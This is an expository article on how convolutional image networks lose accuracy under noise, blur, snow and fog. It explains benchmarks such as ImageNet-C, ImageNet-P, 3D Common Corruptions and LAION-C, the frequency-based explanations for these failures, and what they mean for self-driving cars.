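# Robustness of convolutional networks to rain, snow, noise and other common image corruptions, and what it means for self-driving cars

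## Convolutional networks, image corruptions and the cameras of a self-driving car

A convolutional network is a program that uses the pixels of an image to compute what the image shows. It is a kind of neural network. Its designers fix the order of the calculations, and a training procedure sets the millions of numbers used in them. Road vehicles use such networks to find lanes, cars and people in their camera images.

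When a pedestrian steps off the kerb in falling snow, flakes close to the lens can cover parts of her, snow further away can reduce the contrast between her coat and the street, and snow on the ground can hide the kerb. A human driver finds her harder to see than on a clear day but can still recognise a person. A network that finds pedestrians reliably in clear photographs may find her late, misjudge where she stands, or miss her. This raises the questions of why the network's accuracy falls, what restores it, and what the loss means for a car that has to brake in time.

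### From pixels to a class

A colour photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A convolutional layer slides a much smaller grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, across it. At each position, the layer multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). The sums form a new grid, called the feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs.

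A 3×3 filter with −1 down its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right detects vertical edges. On a surface of uniform brightness, it outputs zero. Where a dark coat of brightness 20 on the left meets white snow of brightness 200 on the right, it outputs 3 × (200 − 20) = 540. If an equally bright snowflake covers the three dark pixels, the output drops to zero and the filter misses the edge.

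Each output of a convolution depends on only a few inputs. The convolution uses the same weights at every position, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner of the image detects the same edge anywhere in it. Pooling layers between the convolutions shrink the feature maps, usually by keeping only the largest value in each small block, so small shifts of an object affect the output less.

Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, describe a network that shows the whole route. It takes an image of 224×224 pixels and applies layer after layer of 3×3 filters, 64 of them in the first layer and 512 in the last. After each convolution the network replaces negative values with zero; without some such step, a stack of convolutions would amount to a single linear operation. Five pooling layers each halve the width and height. Three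 final layers, in which every output depends on every input, turn what is left into 1,000 scores $z_1, \dots, z_{1000}$, one for each class, and a function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the highest probability is the network's answer.

A single 3×3 filter covers very little of a pedestrian. The region of the image that can affect a unit is called its receptive field, and it grows as layers are stacked. Simonyan and Zisserman point out that two layers of 3×3 filters have a receptive field of 5×5 pixels and three layers have one of 7×7. Pooling makes the receptive field grow faster, because each step on a shrunken map spans several pixels of the original image. By the same calculation, a unit in the last convolutional layer of their 16-layer network has a receptive field 196 pixels wide, which is most of the image.

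That figure somewhat overstates how much of the image influences a unit. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculated how much a unit's output changes when each input pixel changes slightly. Pixels near the centre of the field affect the output through many more paths than pixels at the margin, so influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. The width of that curve grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the width of the nominal field grows in proportion to the number of layers. For twenty plain layers of uniform 3×3 filters, their formula gives a standard deviation of under 4 pixels inside a nominal field 41 pixels wide. Pooling and training both widen the effective field, but nearby pixels still have more influence, which is one reason to suspect that networks rely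 more on surface texture than on shape.

The network learns its filters during training, which starts from arbitrary weights. Each step feeds in photographs that people have labelled, measures the error on each as $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Simonyan and Zisserman ran about 370,000 steps with 256 images each, going through the 1.3 million training images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, 74 times. Their 16-layer network has 138 million weights.

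Training favours whatever helps to tell the classes apart in the training photographs. If those photographs contain no snow, training does not penalise a filter that fails in snow. Statisticians call the source of the training images the training distribution. A test score on new images from that source is a fair estimate of accuracy only on further images from the same source.

### Classification, detection and segmentation

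A self-driving car has to know where a pedestrian is to decide whether to brake, so classifying whole photographs is not enough. *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2018) separates classification from tasks that include location. Object detection finds every instance of the chosen categories and draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so road, sky and person get separate regions, but two overlapping pedestrians merge into a single "person" region.

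The score for detection is mean average precision (mAP). The evaluator compares each predicted box with the true one by intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two equal boxes, one shifted sideways by a third of its width, have an IoU of exactly 0.5, the usual threshold for a hit. A second box on the same object counts as a false alarm. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are hits, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. Each box has a confidence value. Accepting only the most confident boxes gives high precision and low recall, and accepting nearly all of them does the reverse. Average precision summarizes this trade-off for one class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. COCO, a common detection benchmark, also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so a COCO mAP is stricter than one at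 0.5 alone and the two figures are not comparable.

Segmentation uses IoU as well, but counts pixels. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, give the formula for a class such as "person":

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of person pixels that the network labels correctly, $FP$ the number of other pixels that it labels "person", and $FN$ the number of person pixels that it labels as another class. The mean over all classes, 19 in Cityscapes, is the mIoU. A fixed guess that ignores the image and gives each position its most frequent class scores about 10%. Large objects dominate the count, so one nearby bus outweighs several distant pedestrians. Cordts and colleagues warn of this and added a second score that gives the pixels of small objects more weight.

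To build a network for either task, designers usually take the convolutional layers of a classifier, called the backbone, and add new layers that output boxes or pixel labels. Most backbones derive from designs for image classification, according to *Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (2025), which traces them back to AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Experiments on photographs of animals and household objects are relevant to self-driving cars because of this shared design, but it gives no reason to expect the same numerical results.

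### Corruptions and attacks

A common corruption is a change to an image that arises without an attacker. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) describe everyday examples such as noise from poor light, blur from a moving camera, frost on a lens or window, and artefacts from compression. They simulated fifteen types of corruption on ImageNet photographs to make ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark.

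Researchers simulate snow partly because real snowfall leaves them without a clear picture of the same scene for comparison. *Event-Based De-Snowing for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports drives through real snowfall with cameras on the dashboard, but the researchers could judge those sequences only by eye because no snow-free pictures of the same moments exist. For measurements, they printed a scene on a poster, moved a camera past it on a slider and ran a snow machine. People can label pedestrians in real snowy pictures by hand, but then the clear and snowy pictures show different streets. Suitable pictures have also been scarce. Earlier lane-detection datasets had rain or fog but no snow-covered roads, according to *SnowyLane* (2025), which offers synthetic images with three levels of snow cover.

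Corruptions are one form of distribution shift, which is any difference between the images a network was trained on and those it processes in use. A new country or camera can also cause one. Cityscapes, which Cordts and colleagues recorded in 50 cities in spring, summer and autumn, contains a mild shift. They deliberately left out heavy rain and snow, which they thought needed specialised techniques and datasets. Even so, a network they trained on 500 of the images scored 4.5 percentage points higher on pictures from cold days than on the full test set, and 0.9 points lower on pictures from warm days. They attributed this to the softer light under cloud. Training specifically for one of these conditions raised the score on that condition but not on the balanced set. Snow could affect the score far more than these differences in light.

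Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ an image with correct label $y$ from the training distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $c$ a corruption from a set $C$. The formula gives the share of correct answers, averaged over images and over corruptions according to how often each occurs. Beside it they put the usual formula for adversarial robustness:

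$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\;\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

Now $\delta$ is a pattern that an attacker adds to the pixels, and the budget $b$ keeps it small, often too small for a person to notice. The minimum means that only the most harmful pattern counts. (Read literally, the formula has one pattern for all images. In practice attackers compute a new one for each image, from the direction in which a change of its pixels raises the network's error fastest.)

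The two formulas can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network. Suppose that a classifier recognises the pedestrian under 99 of 100 equally common patterns of snowflakes. Its average accuracy is 99%, but its accuracy against an adversary who can choose the pattern is 0%. No adversary chooses the pattern of real snow, so the average is the natural measure for weather. However, the average depends on $C$, so a car in Tromsø and a car in Dubai need different averages. A good average over mostly mild weather can also hide failure in a blizzard.

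In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) tested whether training a network to resist adversarial images also helps it resist common perturbations, and vice versa. They trained copies of one convolutional network, ResNet-18, to tell five broad groups of animals apart. One copy trained only on ordinary images, one also on images with ten common perturbations, and others also on adversarial images. Their robustness score is accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on clean ones, so 1 means no loss of accuracy.

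| Training | Mean of ten common perturbations | Noise | Blur | Lower contrast | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| With common perturbations | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| With adversarial images | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

The attack in the last column is a one-step method that uses full knowledge of the network's weights, and the last row shows the copy trained on that same method. Training on common perturbations gave no protection against this attack. Adversarial training clearly improved robustness to noise and blur but reduced robustness to contrast changes, and these effects offset each other in the mean, which stayed at 0.85. Laugros and colleagues conclude from this mean that adversarial training has no bearing on robustness to common perturbations either, and that the two kinds of robustness are therefore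 independent, but their numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. The ten perturbations did not include snow, rain or fog.

### From the camera to the brakes

In a vehicle, the network is part of a system with several stages. A camera, typically behind the windscreen, delivers a stream of images. Perception software, which contains the networks, draws boxes around road users in each image and identifies lanes and drivable surface. Tracking software matches the boxes from one image to the next and estimates each road user's position and speed. Planning software predicts where they will go and chooses a path and speed for the vehicle, and a controller then works the steering and brakes. Many vehicles combine the cameras with radar or with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance.

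The later stages of a self-driving system can compensate for some perception errors but not others. At 50 km/h a car covers almost 14 metres a second, or about 0.8 metres per image at the Cityscapes cameras' rate of 17 images a second. If a snowflake hides a pedestrian in a single image, the tracker can bridge the gap using earlier images. If fog or a film of slush degrades every image, the detector misses her in consecutive images, and the car travels 8 metres during ten such misses before it starts braking. A detector that mistakes a swirl of snow for a person can also make the car brake hard in front of following traffic. Neither mAP nor mIoU measures these effects directly. Both score images, and a missed pedestrian counts the same whether she is on the pavement or in the car's path.

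How much a miss matters also depends on who is responsible for noticing it. With driver assistance, such as automatic emergency braking or lane keeping, a person drives or supervises at all times and has to step in when the system fails. With automated driving, the system does the whole task within the conditions it was designed for, and nobody has to watch the road. Some automated systems still require a person in the seat to take over on request, but that person may be looking elsewhere until the request comes. A detector that is useful for driver assistance can therefore be an unacceptable risk in automated driving.

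### Convolutional networks beside transformers

Much of the evidence on corruptions comes from convolutional networks of the 2010s, and vehicle perception has since moved partly to vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses an operation called attention to compute, for each patch, how much weight to give every other patch, near or far. This gives the network a view of the whole scene from the first layer, whereas a convolutional network has to build one up over successive layers. For driving, *Edge Physical AI Deployment of Vision Transformers on Heterogeneous Edge GPU* (2026) calls one vision transformer, the Swin Transformer, the "de facto standard" for visual perception at several scales.

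Convolutional networks remain contenders for use in cars because they often need less computation than transformers. Plain attention compares every image patch with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of patches. *Learning to Sense for Driving* (2025) concludes that large transformers lead the benchmarks but are hard to run in real time. Small convolutional networks such as MobileNet give up some accuracy for speed. Swin, a transformer, reduces the problem by computing attention only within small windows, so its computation grows in proportion to image size, though fitting such models to the chips in a car was still a research problem in 2026. Some convolutional networks are also too demanding. *AD4AD* (2026), a comparison of methods for spotting unfamiliar objects on the road, rules out the convolutional WideResNet-50 as too complex for onboard hardware and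 tests MobileNet alongside two small transformers.

Many designs use both convolutional layers and transformers. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes hybrids in which convolutional layers extract local features and transformer blocks relate them across the scene and over time. According to *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026), convolutional networks with larger filters and newer training methods have also closed much of the gap with transformers. This evidence comes from research designs, not from the systems carmakers have installed, but it does mean that convolution is still a working part of vehicle perception. Only tests on transformers can settle how far the older findings on noise and snow apply to them.

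## How robustness to corruptions is measured

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by writing programs to corrupt ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which are separate from its training images. The original photographs already had labels, so researchers know the correct label for every corrupted copy.

### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption in four groups:

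| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Gaussian noise adds a random number drawn from a bell curve to every colour value. A wider curve gives stronger noise. Motion blur averages each pixel with its neighbours along a line, as if the camera had moved while the shutter was open. For snow, the program lays bright flecks, smeared in the direction they fall, over a whitened copy of the photograph. For fog, it uses the diamond-square algorithm to generate a different cloud pattern for every image, then mixes the pattern into the photograph. The algorithm starts with random values at the corners of a square, sets each point in between to the average of its neighbours plus a random offset,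 and repeats this on smaller and smaller squares with smaller and smaller offsets.

Each of the 15 corruptions comes in five severities, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions and the whole set has 3.75 million images. The mildest corruptions hardly change a picture, while the strongest can make its subject almost unrecognisable.

The weather group in ImageNet-C does not include rain. The closest corruption is "spatter", which imitates drops of rain or mud on the lens, but it belongs to a separate set of four extra corruptions that researchers may use to tune a network before the test. An ImageNet-C score therefore does not directly measure robustness to rain. Brightness, which represents changes in daylight, is much easier than the other three weather corruptions. Averaged over the severity levels, AlexNet misclassifies 56.5% of brightened images and 86.7% of snowy ones.

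In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, the first version of their paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) barred researchers from training on any of the benchmark's 75 corruptions. In the 2019 version, they only discourage it and ask researchers to disclose it. The purpose is to test how a network handles corruptions it has not been trained on, since people easily handle unfamiliar ones, such as a new photo filter. Earlier experiments had found that training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types, so training on the test corruptions would make a network look more robust than it is.

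The rule still allows training on similar corruptions, such as uniform noise, which draws its random numbers from a flat range instead of a bell curve and looks much like Gaussian noise. A training method can therefore improve the score because its training images resemble the test images. Researchers later built ImageNet-C-bar, a set of deliberately different corruptions, to expose such cases. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem, in which developers improve a metric that stands for a requirement such as robustness but do worse on the requirement itself or the main task. It surveys 74 papers that measured an extra property of this kind. In 62 of them the researchers also tried to improve the metric, and 59 gave no recommendation on how developers should use it.

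The benchmark also has smaller versions, such as CIFAR-10-C, which uses 32×32-pixel images and needs far less computation. In 2018 Hendrycks and Dietterich found that robustness on such small images did not predict robustness on larger ones, so results on CIFAR-10-C are weak evidence of how a network will handle images from a vehicle's camera.

### Corruption error, with and without the clean error

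For a given type of corruption, let $E_s(f)$ be the share of images that network $f$ misclassifies at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}(f)=\frac{E_1(f)+E_2(f)+\dots+E_5(f)}{E_1(\text{AlexNet})+E_2(\text{AlexNet})+\dots+E_5(\text{AlexNet})}$$

and researchers usually give it as a percentage. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error puts hard and easy corruptions on a comparable scale. AlexNet itself scores 100 by definition. Another network could have served as the baseline.

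Here is an example for snow, with invented error rates:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 40% | 55% | 60% | 70% | 75% | 300 |
| AlexNet | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 420 |

Network A's corruption error is 300/420, or 71.4%.

A network that makes fewer mistakes on clean images will usually make fewer on snowy ones as well, even if snow costs it just as much accuracy as before. To separate the two effects, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each network's clean error, $E_0$, at every severity:

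$$\text{Relative CE}(f)=\frac{E_1(f)+\dots+E_5(f)-5\,E_0(f)}{E_1(\text{AlexNet})+\dots+E_5(\text{AlexNet})-5\,E_0(\text{AlexNet})}$$

Suppose Network A has a clean error of 24% and AlexNet has a clean error of 43.5%. The relative corruption error is (300 − 120)/(420 − 217.5), or 88.9%. Averaging this error over the 15 corruptions gives the relative mCE.

The two measures can rank networks in opposite orders. Network B, also hypothetical, has a clean error of 40% and an average error of 62% in snow. Its corruption error is 73.8, slightly worse than Network A's. But its relative corruption error of 54.3 is far better, because snow adds 22 percentage points to its error, compared with 36 for Network A.

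Network A is the better choice for use in snow, because it makes fewer mistakes there and far fewer in clear weather. The relative measure helps researchers tell whether a new design resists corruption better or is just more accurate overall, but it is misleading on its own. A network that picks one of the 1,000 classes at random is wrong 99.9% of the time with or without snow, so its relative mCE is a perfect 0, even though its ordinary mCE would be about 129.

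### The first scores

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks trained only on clean ImageNet images. VGG-19 in the table below is a 19-layer version of the 16-layer network in the previous section. ResNets, a slightly later design, have shortcuts that carry a layer's input past that layer. The last three columns give corruption errors.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE | Snow | Fog | Gaussian noise |
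|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 | 89 | 75 | 89 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 | 86 | 78 | 87 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 78 | 66 | 80 |

Multiplying by AlexNet's error rates converts these scores back into error rates. ResNet-50 misclassified about 68% of the snowy images, 54% of the foggy ones and 71% of those with Gaussian noise, compared with 24% of the clean ones.

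The mCE improved steadily from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but the relative mCE did not. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had hardly changed since AlexNet, and that newer networks did better on corrupted images mostly because they did better on all images.

That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, ResNet-50's relative mCE of 105 averages values as different as 79 in fog, 101 in snow and 146 under elastic distortion, which stretches and squeezes small regions of the picture. Fog reduced ResNet-50's accuracy less than AlexNet's. Second, some networks in the same paper did not follow this pattern. ResNeXt-50, whose clean error of 22.9% is close to ResNet-50's, reached an mCE of 68.2 and a relative mCE of 88.6, and the larger ResNeXt-101 reached 62.2 and 80.1. DenseNet-121 was less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but had a lower mCE, 73.4. The choice of design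 therefore mattered even without changes to training. Later training methods lowered the mCE much further.

### Steadiness from frame to frame

A network's answers can change from one camera image to the next even when the scene barely changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, to measure this. It turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames that differ only slightly. There are ten kinds of sequence. In one, the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time. In others, it rotates, tilts, changes size, brightens or gathers snow.

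The score is the flip probability, the share of steps at which the network changes its answer. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, under perturbation $p$, it is

$$\mathrm{FP}_p=\frac{K_p}{m(n-1)}$$

where $K_p$ is the number of steps, counted over all the sequences, at which the network's answer differs from its answer to the frame before. (Noise has no natural order in time, so for noise the comparison is with the clean first frame.) Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives the flip rate.

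ResNet-18 changed its prediction at 15.6% of the steps when the picture slowly changed size, and ResNet-50 did so at about 7.5% of the steps in the snow sequences. At either rate, a car's classifier processing 17 images a second would change its prediction more than once a second. The comparison is rough because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including many similar dog breeds, and a driving network has far fewer to confuse. Such changes are still a problem for the later stages of a driving system. Tracking software has to determine whether the "cyclist" in this image is the "pedestrian" from the last one, and planning software predicts different movements for the two.

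Steadiness and accuracy under corruption are separate properties. VGG-19 had a worse mCE than ResNet-18 but a better mean flip rate, 66.9 against 72.8. The flip probability also does not measure whether the answers are right. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a post in every frame has a flip probability of zero, so the score is useful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

### What the mCE counts and what the simulations leave out

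The definition of corruption robustness in the previous section weights each corruption by how often it occurs, but the mCE gives every corruption the same weight of one fifteenth. If a training method lowers the three noise scores by 30 points each and changes nothing else, the mCE falls by 6 points, even though the network is no better in snow. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 doesn't show that its average score is 69 for the weather group and 82 for the noise group. Dividing by AlexNet's error also affects how much each corruption counts. One percentage point less error on brightened images lowers the mCE 1.6 times as much as one point less under impulse noise, because AlexNet made fewer mistakes on the brightened images. A carmaker would do better to look at the separate scores and weight them by how often each corruption occurs where its cars drive.

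Another weakness of ImageNet-C is that it corrupts finished photographs. In a real camera, noise arises in the sensor, and its appearance changes as the electronics sharpen, smooth and compress the image. ImageNet-C adds noise after these steps. It also adds falling snow to photographs of any subject, including teapots and goldfish, but never shows snow settled on surfaces such as roads or coats.

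The programs also ignore distance. In real fog, a pedestrian 10 metres away is much clearer than a car 100 metres away, but ImageNet-C spreads its cloud pattern without regard to how far away anything is. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, built a set of 20 corruptions, most of which use the geometry of the scene. Their fog follows a standard optical model:

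$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,\big(1-t(x)\big),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

Here $R(x)$ is the clear image at pixel $x$, $A$ the light scattered by the fog, $d(x)$ the distance to the object and $\beta$ the thickness of the fog. If half the light from an object 50 metres away gets through, 87% gets through from 10 metres and 25% from 100 metres. Motion blur in this set also depends on distance, but it is weaker for distant objects. Defocus blur leaves one range of distances sharp. ImageNet photographs come without distances, so Kar and colleagues estimated them with the MiDaS network.

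They checked the realism of their defocus blur on 200 images by comparing it with the output of Adobe After Effects, a professional visual effects program. A network's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80, and the flat defocus blur of ImageNet-C agreed less well with After Effects. Both versions were simulated, so real out-of-focus photographs might give a different figure.

On Kar and colleagues' version of ImageNet, networks that had done well on ImageNet-C lost much of their accuracy, though the ranking stayed broadly the same. A few differences disappeared, with two training methods that were clearly apart on ImageNet-C scoring about the same. Kar and colleagues also trained a transformer on ImageNet-C's corruptions to estimate the orientation of surfaces. Its error fell by 10% on those corruptions but by only 3% on the 3D ones. Part of that difference must arise because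 the transformer had trained on ImageNet-C's corruptions and not on the 3D ones. The new set has a large gap for driving, since it includes fog but no rain or snow.

Blur depends on the lens as well as on distance. For defocus, ImageNet-C spreads every point of light into a uniform disc. Real lenses also produce other shapes, which can differ between colours and between the centre and the edge of the picture. Coma gives a point of light a tail like a comet's, astigmatism stretches it in one direction, and trefoil gives it three corners. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, modelled how an imperfect lens deforms a light wave, calculated the resulting blurred spot for each colour, and applied it to the ImageNet validation images. They matched the size of the spots to ImageNet-C's defocus blur, so that mainly the shape differed.

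Müller and colleagues had cars in mind. Cameras for mass-produced cars have to be cheap, their lenses vary from one unit to the next, and heat can change a lens in use. The strongest blur in the benchmark is worse than such a camera would produce across a whole image, but they argue that it can be realistic for a distant pedestrian only tens of pixels tall.

In tests of 70 networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost almost 65 percentage points of accuracy under the strongest astigmatism. The networks' ranking under defocus blur correlated only weakly with their rankings under the lens errors, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.276. For two networks picked at random, the better one under defocus blur was also the better one under a lens error about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the pairs that changed order probably had almost equal scores. Even so, ImageNet-C's defocus score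 is a poor basis for choosing a network for a camera with a cheap lens.

Müller and colleagues also trained networks on the lens errors, using a smaller set of 100 ImageNet classes. Averaged over the severities, the accuracy of one network, DenseNet-161, rose by 11 points on ImageNet-C's fog but by only 3 points on its snow. The training may have helped more with fog because fog and lens blur both weaken fine contrast. A follow-up, *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2025), proposed two datasets of realistic lens blur and extended the tests to object detectors.

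### Corruptions that are already in the training data

ImageNet-C tested networks on unfamiliar conditions because ImageNet's training photographs are mostly clean. Many recent networks train on collections such as LAION, which holds at least hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, many of them blurred, noisy, foggy or badly compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that training has already exposed these networks to ImageNet-C's corruptions, so a high score no longer shows that they can handle unfamiliar ones.

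The paper offers three kinds of evidence that ImageNet-C resembles LAION more closely than the paper's new test set does. Searching LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions quickly turned up similar pictures. By a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, ImageNet-C is about 40 from LAION and the new set is about 70. Recent networks also do well on ImageNet-C and much worse on the new set, but this is the weakest evidence because a test can be harder without being less familiar.

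The new LAION-C test set uses six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, one covers it with small stickers cut from other photographs, and one brightens and darkens alternate squares like a chessboard. The others break the picture into vertical lines, shift parts of it sideways, or cover it with geometric shapes. The task is to choose among 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair, so random guessing is right about 6% of the time. Nineteen people did the same task in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. The table gives accuracy in percent.

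| | All six distortions | Mosaic | Chessboard | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G (transformer, large web data) | 67.5 | 48.8 | 97.2 | 53.4 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL (convolutional, large web data) | 54.8 | 53.0 | 77.4 | 20.8 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional, ImageNet only) | 19.9 | 28.0 | 23.4 | 7.0 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 63.4 | 35.7 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 53.1 | 29.1 |

In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich called these "superhuman" classifiers "decidedly subhuman" at coping with corruption. Six years later the best network beat the best person by 12 points on distortions that were probably not in its training data. ResNet-50 remained far behind, and its score on the stickers was close to guessing. ConvNeXt-XXL, which is also convolutional, almost equalled the best person, so convolution itself does not explain ResNet-50's poor results. The two networks differ in size, design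 and training data, so the table cannot be used to separate the effects of these factors.

The best networks probably don't recognise the objects as people do. Li and colleagues found that networks and people made mistakes on different pictures. The stickers hide about 92% of the object at the highest strength, and some networks still name it correctly, apparently from the bits of background between the stickers. Relying on the background could be dangerous on a road, because a pedestrian can appear against any background.

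A self-driving car's network can reasonably be trained on snow, because the developer wants it to recognise pedestrians in snow. But this familiarity changes what a good ImageNet-C score is evidence for. If a network was trained only on clean photographs, a good score suggests that it may also cope with conditions nobody thought to test, whereas for one trained on web pictures, the score is evidence of little beyond robustness to the benchmark's 15 simulated corruptions. LAION-C is a better test of how a network handles unexpected conditions, but it contains no weather corruptions.

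## What noise, blur and weather do inside a convolutional network

ResNet-50 classifies 76% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly but only 39% of the corrupted copies in ImageNet-C. Researchers have linked this drop in accuracy to the network's dependence on fine detail, the way it shrinks its feature maps, the averages stored in its normalisation layers, and the narrow range of images it was trained on.

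The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others. If heavy snow changes some quantity inside a network and also raises its error, that quantity could be causing the errors, or the snow could be causing both separately. Better evidence comes from an intervention, in which researchers change only that quantity, or only the training images, and see whether the error falls.

### Fine and coarse detail

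Any image is a sum of striped patterns, or waves, of different widths, directions and strengths. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of stripes in a given distance. Hair and woven cloth contain high frequencies, while a gradual change from dark road to bright sky contains mostly low ones. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each wave.

Here are two short rows of pixels, with invented brightness values:

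| | Fine stripes | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 140, 100, 140, 100 | 100, 110, 120, 130, 140 |
| After blur | 120, 120, 120, 120 | 105, 115, 125, 135 |
| At half the contrast | 110, 130, 110, 130, 110 | 110, 115, 120, 125, 130 |

The blur averages each pixel with the next one, which removes the fine stripes and leaves the gradual change almost intact. Halving the contrast halves the differences in both rows. In real photographs, however, the coarse waves are much stronger than the fine ones, so lowering the contrast removes far more coarse content than fine. ImageNet-C's fog also acts mainly at low frequencies, because its cloud pattern is smooth. Gaussian noise adds waves of every frequency in about equal strength. A photograph's coarse waves are strong enough to stand out against this noise, but its fine waves often are not.

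Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured these differences between corruptions and then tested which frequencies matter to a network. They added one wave at a time to the test images:

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here $X$ is the clean image, $U_{i,j}$ a wave with a single frequency and direction, $v$ its strength, and $r$ either +1 or −1 at random. Measuring the error for every wave gives a map of the network's sensitivity. On ImageNet, the waves had a typical strength of about 7% of the brightness range, yet some reduced accuracy to below 30%. A network with ordinary training was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. A copy trained on images with Gaussian noise was much less sensitive to high-frequency waves, but more sensitive than the ordinary network to the lowest frequencies.

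The same pattern appears in the corruption scores. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities. In the last two rows, a filter removes either the high frequencies (low-pass) or the lowest frequencies (high-pass) from every image before the network processes it.

| Network | Clean | Gaussian noise | Frosted-glass blur | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
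| Ordinary training | 76 | 45 | 42 | 57 | 44 |
| Trained with Gaussian noise | 74 | 70 | 52 | 47 | 36 |
| With low-pass filter | 71 | 49 | 60 | 40 | 35 |
| With high-pass filter | 75 | 40 | 35 | 65 | 49 |

(These accuracies are higher than those in the previous section, probably because Yin and colleagues applied the corruptions themselves instead of using the compressed files of ImageNet-C.)

Noise training raised accuracy by 25 points on noise and by 10 on frosted-glass blur, but lowered it by 10 in fog and 9 at low contrast. Yin and colleagues' explanation is that noise training makes a network rely more on coarse content, which fog and low contrast damage. The two filters test this explanation more directly, and the results support it. The low-pass filter, which forces the network to use coarse content, changed its scores in the same directions as noise training did. The high-pass filter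 had the opposite effect on every corruption in the table.

The trade-off was larger on the small images of CIFAR-10-C. Noise training lowered accuracy from 90% to 72% in fog and from 82% to 57% at low contrast, though it raised accuracy in snow from 85% to 88%. A developer who adds noise to training images to prepare a car's camera for night driving could therefore make the network worse in fog. Adversarial training had a similar drawback, which fits the loss of robustness to contrast changes that Laugros and colleagues found. A network trained with AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image transformations, avoided the trade-off. It scored 95% both in fog and at low contrast, even though Yin and colleagues had removed brightness and contrast changes from the mixture.

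An experiment by Yin and colleagues shows that knowing the frequencies of a corruption isn't enough to predict which training will help against it. They trained a network on random noise with the same mixture of frequencies as the fog corruption. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the strongest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail without losing much, but that coarse content carries too much of the information it needs.

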